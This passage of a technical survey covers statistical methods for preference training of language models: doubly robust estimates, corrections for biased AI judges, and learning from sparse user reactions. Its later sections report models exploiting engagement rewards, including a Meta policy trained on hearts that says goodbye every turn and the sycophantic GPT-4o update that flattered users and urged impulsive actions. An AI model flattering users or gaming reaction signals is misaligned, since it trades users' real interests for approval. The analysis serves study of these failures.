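V / n + terms of order e₁ / n and e₂ / n + a term of order e₁² × e₂².

Every term except the last vanishes as n grows, and the last is zero if either e₁ or e₂ is zero. The estimate is therefore consistent if either the preference model or the sampling policy is correct.

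V / n is the efficiency bound, the smallest mean squared error that any well-behaved estimate can reach in large samples without assuming that people's preferences are known. The doubly robust estimate reaches it if both errors shrink to zero and their product shrinks faster than 1/√n. Errors that each fall in proportion to n^(−0.3) are enough. In the example, the bound corresponds to a standard error of 0.015 for 1,000 pairs. Importance sampling has a standard error of 0.026, and the doubly robust estimate has one of 0.016 even when g always outputs 0.5.

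A similar result covers training. Suppose the developer chooses the policy with the highest doubly robust estimate, minus the usual penalty β × KL. Its true win rate then falls short of the best available policy's by at most a constant times

β + √(v / n) + v / n + e₁ × e₂,

where v measures how many different policies the developer can choose from. Coverage must hold for every one of those policies.

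If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, rewards are bounded and the best policy is among the candidates, the same kind of bound applies to the average reward. Xu and colleagues compare it with bounds for PPO and DPO. Here e₁ is the error of the reward model:

| Method | Bound on the shortfall in average reward, up to constants |
|---|---|
| DRPO | β + √(v / n) + v / n + e₁ × e₂ |
| PPO | β + √(v / n) + v / n + e₁ |
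| DPO | exp(−c / β) + √(v / n) / β + e₂ |

If both errors are 0.1, the last term is 0.01 for DRPO and 0.1 for the other two. The DPO bound requires stronger conditions, including that every possible response has at least some fixed probability and that the best response beats the next best by at least c. The first condition can't hold in any useful way for text because there are far too many possible responses.

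These are only upper bounds, but Xu and colleagues add that in some cases PPO's performance does fall in proportion to the reward model's error, and a wrong reference policy lowers DPO's performance by a fixed amount, however much data it has.

A more serious problem is in the constants. In the proofs, the product e₁ × e₂ has a factor of W, the largest weight, while PPO's e₁ has a factor of only √W. If W is 10,000, DRPO's last term is smaller than PPO's only if the sampling probabilities are accurate to within about 1%. Whole responses can easily have weights that large. The term √(v / n) is also unhelpful for large networks. If v is near the number of parameters, say a billion, then with 100,000 pairs the term is 100, but a win rate cannot fall short by more than 1. The theorems explain why combining the two parts should help, but they don't predict how well a language model will do.

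### Training with clipped weights

At each training step, DRPO does three things with a labelled pair:

1. The current policy writes two or three new responses to the prompt, and the preference model compares them with the labelled ones. Training pushes up the probability of each new response in proportion to its predicted chance of winning.
2. The algorithm compares the person's choice with the prediction. If the model gave the chosen response a 90% chance, the error is 0.1, and if it gave it 20%, the error is 0.8. Training raises the log-probability of the chosen response in proportion to this error times the response's weight, and lowers that of the rejected response in the same way.
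3. A KL penalty holds the policy close to the estimated sampling policy.

If nobody recorded the sampling policy, the developer can estimate it by training a model to imitate the responses in the dataset.

Xu and colleagues clip the weights to between 0.04 and 2.5, a range they call "fairly casual". The summaries in their experiments have at most 128 tokens. A slight change in the policy can bring a summary of that length to the upper limit, because its log-ratio only has to average 0.007 per token. A pair whose weights lie outside the limits still affects training, because the algorithm treats the clipped weight as a fixed number and multiplies it by the log-probability.

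Clipping deliberately uses wrong weights. This does not bias the estimate if the preference model is right. If the model is wrong, knowing the sampling policy exactly no longer guarantees the right answer, because the clipped weights correct only part of the model's error. In the example with g at 0.5, clipping lowers B's weight from 4 to 2.5 and the correction from 0.12 to 0.07, so the estimate is 0.57 instead of 0.62. More data would not bring it closer to 0.62.

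When both weights in a pair hit the same limit, they cancel in the estimate of the win rate, but the training step still raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with equal weight on each. DPO's update has the same form, except that it measures the error against the prediction implied by the policy. In practice, DRPO may therefore work much like reinforcement learning on a preference model with a DPO-like update added.

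### Experiments with DRPO

To test the estimate, Xu and colleagues had language models continue film reviews from their first five words. A sentiment classifier supplied the true scores, and simulated judges chose between continuations according to the Bradley-Terry model. The target policy was trained with DPO, and its true win rate was 0.681 when the model had 125 million parameters. The wrong preference model gave random numbers between 0 and 1, and the wrong sampling policy was the same language model before it was trained to write reviews.

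They repeated the test with a 7-billion-parameter model. Taking square roots of the mean squared errors they report gives these typical errors in the estimated win rate:

| | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 3,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.020 |
| Wrong preference model | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.129 |
| Wrong sampling policy | 0.259 | 0.146 | 0.092 |
| Both wrong | 0.515 | 0.263 | 0.214 |

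One correct part is clearly better than none. If chance were the only source of error, six times as many pairs would cut the error by a factor of about 2.4. With the wrong sampling policy, the error fell by a factor of 2.8, as the theory predicts. With the wrong preference model, it fell by a factor of only 1.2 and seems to level off near 0.13. Clipping is a likely reason, since even this test capped the weights, at 100 when the sampling policy was right. The larger test is therefore stronger evidence that a good preference model makes up for wrong weights than that correct weights make up for a wrong preference model.

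The training experiments used two tasks from earlier sections. On TL;DR, the summarisation task, they trained Pythia 1B and used a public model as the sampling policy. That model had been trained on a filtered part of the data, so the policy was somewhat wrong. GPT-4o-mini compared the summaries. DRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model did substantially better than PPO and DPO, and it beat all seven DPO variants tested. Its win rates against the variants ranged from 57.5% against ORPO, which needs no reference policy, to 98.5% against IPO. Against Dr. DPO and rDPO, two variants designed for noisy labels, it won 72.5% and 65.0% of comparisons.

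The result against IPO is odd, because in theory IPO maximises the same win rate as DRPO. The margin may be this large mainly because DPO and most of its variants ran with default settings. The judge was also told to prefer the shorter summary if it was clear, which could favour some methods over others.

On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, DRPO won 57% of comparisons with PPO when both used the same reward model, and it did about as well as DPO. A second version did better than both by using a general preference model, which predicts preferences directly from pairs of responses and can represent cyclic preferences. The comparison with PPO is the most informative because both methods learn from new responses and share a reward model, while DPO trains only on the original pairs. No experiment removed only the correction from DRPO, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from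 double robustness.

### Variance reduction without importance weights

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, use a second preference model for a different purpose. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), keeps the ordinary loss of a reward model or of DPO and adds two terms:

loss = loss on collected pairs with human labels
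− loss on the same pairs with predicted labels
+ loss on new pairs with predicted labels.

The sampling policy can generate any number of new pairs, and the auxiliary preference model predicts their labels. The added terms correct for chance in which pairs the dataset contains. Suppose the loss on the collected pairs is 0.60 with human labels and 0.58 with predicted labels, while the loss on a large number of new pairs is 0.62 with predicted labels. The collected pairs were then slightly easier than the new ones, and the corrected loss is 0.60 − 0.58 + 0.62 = 0.64.

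If the developer knows the sampling policy, the added terms cancel on average, even if the auxiliary model is inaccurate. If that model is also accurate, the terms reduce the variance of the result. VRPO needs no importance weights, so a single pair can't dominate the loss the way it can with DRPO.

However, VRPO still fits the sampling policy's pairs, not those of the policy in training. Ye and colleagues prove that it estimates the same best-fitting parameters as the ordinary loss and reduces only the random error around them. In the earlier example with three responses, the unweighted fit ranked A above B although most people prefer B. VRPO would produce the same wrong ranking with less noise.

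VRPO is also doubly robust, but only if the main model can represent people's preferences exactly. This guarantee adds less than it seems to, because ordinary training is already consistent in that case. VRPO's main advantage in variance also disappears there, according to the paper's theorem. The method is most useful when the main model is too simple, the auxiliary model is better, and the sampling policy is known.

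The reported results are strong. On HH-RLHF, a GPT judge preferred VRPO's answers to DPO's 78% to 81% of the time, depending on the sampling temperature. Ye and colleagues built VRPO on a version of DPO with a different loss function, called DPO-hinge, and VRPO beat that version by 81% to 84%, so the loss function doesn't explain the gain. On AlpacaEval's instructions, with answers from the model before preference training as the opponent, the length-controlled win rates were:

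| Method | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| VRPO | 93.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 92.2 |
| rDPO | 86.9 |
| DRPO | 86.4 |
| DPO | 83.9 |

DRPO outperforms DPO here but not the best methods for noisy labels. Xu and colleagues suggest that their preference model would do better if it also allowed for flipped labels. VRPO's advantage over DPO was smaller on TL;DR, where the sampling policy was somewhat wrong, as expected since VRPO relies on that policy.

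### Errors that neither part can correct

Double robustness protects against an error in either the preference model or the sampling policy. A developer who has just generated the responses should know the sampling policy, and so benefits mainly from protection against a poor preference model. With a public dataset whose responses come from unknown models, the weights are less reliable, so the developer depends on the preference model.

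The correction fails without overlap. Suppose the sampling policy in the two-response example never produces B. Every pair then contains A twice, and people choose at random, so a model that always predicts 0.5 appears perfect. The estimate is 0.50, although the target policy would win 66% of comparisons. If the sampling policy produces B once in 1,000 responses, B's weight is 800. A dataset of 1,000 pairs will contain about two mixed pairs, and the vote on each will move the estimate up or down by 0.2. Yang and colleagues found the same weakness in their simulations.

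Selecting pairs after sampling them can make both parts of the estimate fail at once. The gardening company in the earlier audit withheld nearly identical answers. If a developer did that in the two-response example, only mixed pairs would remain, and B would make up half of the responses instead of a fifth. With a correct preference model, the estimate would be 0.56, because the opponents no longer represent the sampling policy. With a model that always predicts 0.5 and the correct token probabilities, it would be 0.88. Keeping the withheld pairs in the calculation fixes this. Identical responses need no vote, because their weights cancel in the correction and the direct part uses only their text. Datasets such as HelpSteer3-Preference, in which two different models write each pair, also violate the assumption that responses are drawn independently from one policy.

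The theorems also assume that the recorded votes reflect the preferences the developer cares about. Suppose only 40% of users prefer B to A, but they are 3.5 times as likely to vote as the others. B still gets 0.4 × 3.5 / (0.4 × 3.5 + 0.6) = 70% of the votes, so the developer sees the same numbers as before and the estimate is still 0.62. Among all users, however, the target policy would win only 44% of comparisons. A preference model trained on these votes would predict 70% and match the recorded choices perfectly, leaving nothing to correct. The same problem arises if the annotators' preferences differ from the users'.

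A second doubly robust estimate could combine predictions of the missing votes with weights based on each person's chance of voting. Researchers have tried this on implicit feedback. But it would fail in the same way if the decision to vote depends on unrecorded satisfaction.

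## Filling gaps in human judgment with AI labels

Many developers fill gaps in human judgment with an AI judge, a language model that compares two answers at a much lower cost than a person. Typically the judge labels every pair and people label a few. But an AI judge's preferences can differ systematically from people's. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists three known biases: towards longer answers, the answer shown first, and answers from models similar to the judge.

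More AI labels don't necessarily make a better reward model. In one round of work on *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues added new preference pairs to a small checked set. The reward model's average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points when AI judges alone screened the new pairs, and by 2.3 points when people screened them.

### Why pooling keeps the bias

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs, each with a longer and a shorter answer. The AI judge picks the longer answer in 70% of them, and people would pick it in 55%. If people label a random 1,000 pairs and the judge labels the other 9,000, the longer answer wins

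0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 70% = 68.5%.

With 100,000 pairs and the same 1,000 human labels, the figure would be 69.9%, so adding AI labels moves the result further from what people want. Training also increases the error. If the answers differ only in length, a 68.5% preference for the longer one corresponds to a lead of 0.78 points under the Bradley-Terry model, while 55% corresponds to 0.20. With β = 0.1, the 0.78-point lead multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 2,400, and the 0.20-point lead multiplies them by about 7.

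A residual correction uses the human labels to measure the judge's error instead. The judge also labels the 1,000 pairs that people labelled, and the developer subtracts the difference:

corrected share = 70% − (70% − 55%) = 55%.

The human labels alone would also have given 55% here, but a random sample rarely matches the whole dataset exactly. If the sample happened to contain more good long answers than usual, the judge might pick the longer answer in 73% of the sample and people in 58%. The correction would still give 70% − 15% = 55%, while the human labels alone would give 58%.

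How much AI labels help depends on how often the AI judge agrees with people. With 1,000 human labels, the human average has a standard error of 1.6 points. With many more AI labels added, the corrected figure has a standard error of 1.1 points if the judge agrees with people on 85% of pairs. If they agree on only 65%, it is 1.8 points, which is worse than ignoring the judge. This can be fixed by adding and subtracting λ times the judge's label instead of the full label. At 65% agreement, the best λ is about 0.31, which lowers the standard error to 1.5 points.

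Statisticians now call this approach prediction-powered inference. Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that, when used to estimate an average, it is algebraically the same as a survey estimator from 1976, and that the version with λ also has a counterpart in survey sampling.

### A corrected loss for DPO

Training needs more than one corrected percentage, because the policy has to learn which kinds of answers the judge gets wrong. Xia and colleagues therefore apply the correction to the DPO loss. In their method, debiased DPO (DB-DPO),

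loss = average over AI-labelled pairs of ℓ(AI label)
− average over human-labelled pairs of w × [ℓ(AI label) − ℓ(human label)],

where ℓ is the ordinary DPO loss for a pair with the given label. Without w, these are the same three terms as in VRPO, with an AI judge as the auxiliary model.

The term in square brackets is zero when the judge and the person agree. When they disagree, it equals s, the lead that the policy's implied scores give to the response the person chose. Training can therefore always lower the loss by raising s. In ordinary DPO, the push toward a label weakens as the policy comes to agree with it, but the push from this correction stays constant. A flexible policy could therefore lower the loss by making s very large on a few disputed pairs. The theorems of Xia and colleagues rule this out by assuming that scores are bounded.

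The weight w is needed when different models wrote the AI-labelled and human-labelled pairs. It is the same product of two ratios that Ackermann and colleagues use, with the source of the AI-labelled pairs in the numerator and the source of the human-labelled pairs in the denominator. If the source of the human-labelled pairs rarely wrote long answers, few of those pairs can show the judge's bias towards length, and w gives those few more weight.

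A developer who doesn't know the second source's probabilities can estimate each ratio with a classifier that predicts which source a response came from. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of responses from both and gives a response a 75% chance of coming from the first source, the ratio is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. Xia and colleagues train one classifier on each half of the prompts and use it only on the other half, so that no classifier scores pairs it was trained on.

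The weight corrects for differences in responses but not in prompts, because the method assumes that both sets of pairs share one prompt distribution. For example, the human labels might come from a public dataset of programming questions, on which the judge agrees with people, while the AI labels cover medical questions, on which long answers mislead it. The correction would then be zero, and the medical bias would remain. If both sets contained some medical questions, the developer could add a ratio for the prompts, but Xia and colleagues' method doesn't include one.

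Their main theorem assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that the policy can express the true scores. Under an additional condition on the policy's complexity, the trained policy's average reward falls short of the best policy's by at most a constant times

[√(v / N) + √(v × ν / n) + √ν × (error in w)] / (β × ε).

Here N is the number of AI labels, n the number of human labels, v the complexity of the policy and ν the rate at which the judge disagrees with people. In the second term, halving the disagreement rate has the same effect as doubling the number of human labels. The third term disappears if the developer knows w exactly. The bound cannot predict actual performance because ε, the lowest probability that the reference policy gives any response, is practically zero for text.

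### Correcting a win rate

Xia and colleagues' second method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model. It estimates how often people would prefer the trained policy's responses to the reference policy's. The AI judge compares new responses from the two policies, and DIPO corrects the result by subtracting the judge's average error on the human-labelled pairs.

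This is a doubly robust estimate like the one in DRPO, with the judge as the preference model. But the human-labelled pairs don't have to come from either policy, so each weight is a product of two ratios instead of a single ratio, which makes extreme weights more likely.

As in DRPO, the estimate is right on average no matter how biased the judge is, provided the developer knows which policy wrote the human-labelled responses. Xia and colleagues also prove that a version using the judge's exact probabilities reaches the efficiency bound. This second result holds only if there are far more AI-labelled prompts than human labels and the judge's probabilities approach those of people, which rules out a judge with a lasting bias. The result applies to measuring a fixed policy, not to training one.

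For training, their bound on the shortfall in win rate includes a term of √(v / n), without ν, so it doesn't show that a better judge reduces the number of human labels needed. The bound also includes any gap left because training didn't find the best policy, and nothing guarantees that this gap is small.

### Experiments with models in place of people

Xia and colleagues tested both methods on film reviews, summaries of Reddit posts and single-turn dialogue. A sentiment classifier supplied the reliable labels for the reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for the other two tasks. No person labelled any pair in these experiments. The training sets had 5,000, 14,764 and 12,478 prompts respectively. By default, 20% had reliable labels, or about 1,000, 2,950 and 2,500 pairs.

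The researchers built a bias into each AI judge. The review judge picked the first answer when the two were close, the summary judge favoured longer summaries, and the dialogue judge favoured responses that it was itself likely to write. The judges agreed with the reliable labels on only 63% to 67% of pairs.

The table shows percentage win rates against the untuned model's continuations for reviews and against the dataset's own answers for the other tasks. The last two columns show results with Haiku and GPT-6 Luna, respectively, as the evaluator. DIPO+ adds a second win-rate estimate from the reliable labels alone.

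| Method | Reviews | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pooled labels | 83.1 | 71.8 / 71.9 | 57.0 / 53.8 |
| DB-DPO | 86.8 | 74.6 / 74.1 | 59.7 / 55.4 |
| DPO, all labels reliable | 89.9 | 81.6 / 77.2 | 64.5 / 58.9 |
| IPO, pooled labels | 70.2 | 65.6 / 67.7 | 58.8 / 54.7 |
| DIPO | 73.5 | 69.8 / 67.0 | 60.6 / 57.1 |
| DIPO+ | 86.8 | 75.8 / 72.2 | 62.7 / 57.6 |
| IPO, all labels reliable | 89.5 | 78.3 / 77.2 | 63.6 / 59.1 |

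When judged by the evaluator that supplied the reliable labels, DB-DPO closed between 29% and 55% of the gap between training on pooled labels and training on fully reliable labels. On summaries, DB-DPO with 10% reliable labels did slightly better than pooling with 30% according to Haiku (73.4% against 72.5%), and about equally well according to GPT-6 Luna. The dialogue results are less certain because each win rate has a margin of error of 1.9 points from the choice of test prompts alone. Each result also comes from a single training run.

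The large gains from DIPO+ are hard to interpret because it adds the second estimate at full weight. As Xia and colleagues acknowledge, this doubles the win-rate part of the objective but leaves the KL penalty unchanged, which has the same effect as halving β.

There is little evidence on the density ratio. Replacing it with 1 lowered the summary win rates by 0.5 to 2 points. But the researchers clipped the weights to between 0.8 and 1.25, so even an accurate ratio could have only a small effect. Widening that range made both versions of DIPO worse.

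The comparison also lacks a policy trained only on the reliable 20%. Judges that agree with the reliable labels so rarely may add more noise than information, so the AI labels might not have helped at all. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes this baseline, but it trains image generators, not language models. It uses real human labels for 1,250 pairs of images and AI labels for another 3,750, from a judge that agreed with people 83% of the time.

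On PickScore, an automatic measure of human preference, the smaller of the two models scored 21.76 with the human labels alone, 21.71 with pooled labels and 21.91 with a correction like DB-DPO's. It scored 21.88 with human labels for all 5,000 pairs. On a second measure, pooling beat human labels alone, and the correction beat both. In blind comparisons, about 20 people preferred the corrected model's images to the pooled model's 54% of the time overall and 57% of the time for visual quality. The correction made little difference on another dataset, where the judge agreed with people 93% of the time.

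Pham and colleagues also warn against correcting a judge with labels it has already learned from. Such a judge matches those labels unusually well, so its measured error is too small. When the model in training served as its own judge, the correction raised its score by only 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the external judge. The same problem would arise if a developer used human-labelled pairs as examples in the judge's prompt and then measured the judge's error on those same pairs.

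### Choosing which pairs people label

So far, the human-labelled pairs have been a random sample. Having people confirm easy decisions seems wasteful, and *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) proposes sending them mainly the cases where the model is unsure. This can reduce the number of human labels needed, but the simple subtraction no longer works because the labelled pairs aren't a random sample.

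Suppose the judge has low confidence on 2,500 of the 10,000 pairs and tends to rely on length for them. It picks the longer answer in 85% of these hard pairs, while people would pick it in 40%. On the other 7,500 pairs, the figures are 65% and 60%. The overall shares are still 70% for the judge and 55% for people. If people label only hard pairs, the measured difference is 45 points, and the "corrected" share is 70% − 45% = 25%.

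The remedy is the inverse propensity weight from the film example. The developer divides each difference between the judge's label and the person's by the probability of sending that pair to a person. If that probability is 24% for hard pairs and 8% for the others, people label 600 of each. The judge picks the longer answer 270 times more often than people do in the first group and 30 times more often in the second, so the corrected share is

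70% − (270 / 0.24 + 30 / 0.08) / 10,000 = 70% − 15% = 55%.

The next table compares four ways to allocate 1,200 human labels. The standard errors are calculated on the assumption that whenever the judge and a person disagree, the judge picks the longer answer.

| Hard pairs sent | Other pairs sent | Simple subtraction | Weighted correction | Standard error of weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
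| 12% | 12% | 55.0% | 55.0% | 1.0 points |
| 24% | 8% | 45.0% | 55.0% | 0.9 points |
| 45% | 1% | 27.5% | 55.0% | 2.0 points |
| 48% | 0% | 25.0% | 58.8% | 0.3 points |

Moderate routing helps, and a random sample would need about 1,600 labels to match the precision of the second row. In the third row, the estimate is less precise than with random selection because each of the few disagreements outside the hard group counts 100 times. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports the same problem in experiments and recommends a compromise between random and targeted selection. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) describe targeted selection as brittle when the model's uncertainty scores are noisy, and they learn a smoother rule from the data.

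The estimate in the last row is wrong, even though it has the smallest standard error. Without overlap outside the hard group, the formula treats the judge as perfect there.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, deliberately make a similar assumption. They train a reward model on an AI judge's labels for all pairs. People then label pairs on which the reward model neither clearly supports nor strongly contradicts the judge's label. The method reverses strongly contradicted labels without human review, and keeps strongly supported ones after people have checked a sample of less than 0.1% of the data. On HH-RLHF and TL;DR, this matched full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human effort.

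That is a large saving, and correcting individual labels is a different aim from estimating an average. But a reward model trained on labels from a judge that consistently favors longer responses will learn the same bias. Its scores will then strongly support the judge's worst mistakes about length, so those pairs will look correctly labeled. The small check might reveal a gross mismatch with people's preferences, but it would probably miss a difference of five points.

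The weights matter just as much in ranking models. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, simulated a comparison site with ten models, 10,000 votes cast by a reward model in place of people, and an AI judge for another 30,000 prompts. The site mostly compared models near the top of the ranking, but chose a pair at random 10% of the time. They computed intervals meant to contain the true difference between two models' scores 90% of the time. For the worst-covered pair, the intervals contained it 88% of the time with recorded probabilities as weights, and 0% of the time with a standard prediction-powered method that didn't use these weights.

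The judge's predictions also reduced the mean squared error of the scores by 36% compared with weighted votes alone. Sargent and colleagues prove that an imperfect judge can't fully replace human votes. If the chance of comparing two models falls to zero over time, no well-behaved estimate of their win rate can keep the usual precision. However, this experiment selected pairs of models rather than answers that the judge found hard.

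### Error imputation in recommender systems

Doubly robust methods for recommenders work in a similar way. To train a rating predictor, they need its error on every film, including films a user never rated. A second model fills in (imputes) the missing errors, and the methods use the observed ratings to correct its estimates, as in the film example. An AI judge has the same role as the imputation model when it labels pairs nobody judged.

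Developers of language models have two advantages over developers of recommender systems. A recommender's imputation model usually learns from the same self-selected ratings that later correct it, whereas an AI judge can be trained on other data. More importantly, developers of language models can choose which pairs people label, while a recommender's users decide which films to rate. Developers should choose pairs for human labelling with known, non-zero probabilities and record those probabilities with the labels. If annotators may skip pairs, the propensity also depends on the chance that they respond, so it is no longer known.

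The gardening company could use an AI judge for the 15,000 pairs that its users saw but didn't vote on. It shouldn't correct the judge with the 5,000 votes it already has, because nobody knows how likely each user was to vote. Instead, it could draw 1,000 of the 20,000 pairs at random and pay people to label all of them. This would correct the judge towards the paid labelers' preferences, which may still differ from the users'.

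## Learning from users who choose whether to react

Reactions inside a chat application are easy to collect, and they come from users who asked the question themselves. But these users decide whether to react, as film viewers decide whether to submit a rating. Some reactions are explicit, such as a thumbs-up. Others are implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that a developer takes as a sign of satisfaction. A user who copies an answer probably found it useful. Regenerating an answer (asking for a new version) is harder to interpret, because the first one may have been bad or the user may just want a choice. Continuing the chat can mean interest or an unanswered question. Most answers get no reaction, and a silent user may have been unhappy or satisfied, or may never have read the answer.

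### How often people react

*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, over nine weeks. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and in 2% of conversations. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages in Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, receive a Love Reaction, a heart that users can choose by holding a finger on a message. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 1% to 3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

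These figures are measured variously per turn, conversation, message and user, so they don't show which product's users react most. But the rates per answer are far below the 5% rate for the least active viewers in the film example. A reaction with a propensity of 0.1% gets a weight of 1,000.

Most of the reactions users give are positive. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), 75.7% of a sample of thumbs ratings on answers from Anthropic's Claude were thumbs-up in October 2024, and 73.4% were in November. The paper warns that people who give these ratings are a self-selected group and that their chats may differ from typical ones.

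Suppose 12 of every 1,000 users react, and nine of them give a thumbs-up. Perhaps 900 users were satisfied and 1% of them reacted, compared with 3% of the other 100. Or perhaps only 500 were satisfied and 1.8% of them reacted, compared with 0.6% of the rest. Both cases produce nine thumbs-up and three thumbs-down, so the counts alone can't distinguish them. *Who's in Charge?* still treats trends within thumbs data as informative, which is reasonable if users' reaction habits stay the same. The standards of regular voters on Arena rose over time, which is a reason to check whether those habits have changed.

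Developers can cover more answers by analysing what users write next. *Reading Between the Lines* estimates users' satisfaction from the sentiment of their messages. This method can't assess the last answer in a conversation, because no user message follows it. The data has 6,300 conversations and 36,000 turns, so the method misses more than one answer in six, including those that solved the problem and those that made the user give up.

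Chang and colleagues recorded behaviour that users show without deciding to give feedback. They paid online workers to question language models about topics from Wikipedia while software tracked their mouse and, through a webcam, their gaze. Workers had to state a preference before asking the next question, so none could withhold feedback. Reward models given only the text predicted these preferences with about 55% accuracy on 695 side-by-side tasks. Adding mouse and gaze features raised accuracy to 64%.

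The gain may be somewhat too high, because Chang and colleagues used all the data to choose the 50 most useful features before they cross-validated the model. Mouse data was most informative for long answers, which people have to scroll through. This makes the signal practical for ordinary products, but also dependent on the length of the answer and the layout of the page.

### What reactions reward in practice

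Meta's CharacterFlywheel team, whose reward models for invented characters lost accuracy on new batches, also tried to learn from users' reactions. It trained separate models to predict whether a user would continue within ten minutes, give a heart, give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write feedback. Each model counted the absence of its signal as a zero. If only satisfied people give a positive reaction, such a model estimates

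P(reaction) = P(satisfied) × P(reacts, if satisfied).

An answer can therefore score well because it satisfies more people or because it makes satisfied people more likely to react.

Nie and colleagues found that when the model asks a clarifying question, users often wait and give their thumbs-up to the final answer instead. Suppose a clarifying question satisfies 80% of users, of whom 0.1% give a thumbs-up, while an immediate answer satisfies 60%, of whom 2% do. The overall thumbs-up rates are then 0.08% and 1.2%, so a model trained on them would favour the immediate answer by a factor of 15. In Meta's data, this bias favoured wordy answers over clarifying questions.

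Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common, so the signal models rewarded flattery. The models also relied too much on how pleased the user had seemed in earlier turns, which is weak evidence of the quality of the latest answer.

The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model can therefore predict reactions fairly well by recognising the use, without learning what makes one answer better than another. A fixed bonus for role-play would cancel out when training compares answers to the same prompt, but the model would still have learned little about the quality of those answers.

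*Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, describes a general remedy for such shortcuts. Its method, DeconfoundLM, removes the effect of known confounders from the reward before training, but it cannot correct for confounders that nobody recorded. For Meta's data, applying the method could mean comparing each reaction with the average for the same use. In simulations, it scored over 16% higher than the alternatives when confounders were entangled with the text.

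Nie and colleagues concluded that their signal models were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. They used two of them, for continuing and thumbs-up, only as extra scores when choosing which of several generated answers the model should imitate. In a small study, both had largely agreed with the main reward model, and their scores had risen from version 7 to version 12. This agreement offers only limited reassurance, because version 12 reduced engagement depth.

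Han and colleagues, another Meta team, did use reactions as a direct reward. They trained a model, P[Love], on a million examples to predict whether an answer would receive a heart. Of these examples, 100,000 had one. Raising the share of hearts from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the predicted odds of a heart by about 111 but should leave the ranking of answers roughly unchanged.

They chose hearts partly because hearts were linked to later use. When the share of a new user's messages with hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day, the odds that the person was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This suggests that hearts carry some information about satisfaction, although enthusiastic people may be more likely both to send hearts and to return.

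P[Love] was good at its narrow task. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in randomised tests. Han and colleagues then trained two policies with P[Love] as an additional reward and compared them with a policy trained without it:

| Weight on P[Love] | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
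|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The most heavily trained policy sometimes said goodbye in every turn, even when the user had not tried to leave. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often use hearts to close a conversation. Both trained policies also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

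The goodbyes explain little of the 28% increase, though. If such messages still get twice as many hearts, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to the total number of hearts. Most of the increase probably came from a warmer tone, which Han and colleagues describe as the most visible change. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

Because the team assigned users to the policies at random, the test shows that training caused users to give more hearts, but not whether it made them more satisfied. Suppose half of the users were satisfied at first, and 0.2% of those gave a heart, for an overall rate of 0.1%. A rise to 0.128% could mean that 64% were now satisfied, or that half were still satisfied but 0.256% of them now gave a heart.

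### The flattering ChatGPT update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began a full rollback three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs signal probably made the sycophancy worse, because users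 sometimes favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not report an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Nie and colleagues regard the flattery at the ends of their own chats as the same problem, but OpenAI did not report when in a conversation users reacted.

Before the release, OpenAI had tested the model on a small number of users. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use, and the results looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. Those reactions are a weak check on a model trained partly on thumbs ratings, because if people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, they will distort both the training and the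 test.

Selection bias is only part of the problem. Even if every user had rated every answer, many might have preferred the flattering ones at that moment. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would change what OpenAI measures, whereas correcting for missing ratings would only improve its estimate of users' immediate reactions. OpenAI also planned a test phase, whose participants would again be volunteers.

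### ImplicitRM: four groups behind every copy

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* proposes a method, ImplicitRM, for learning from copies without counting silence as dislike. It assumes that

copy = satisfied × acts,

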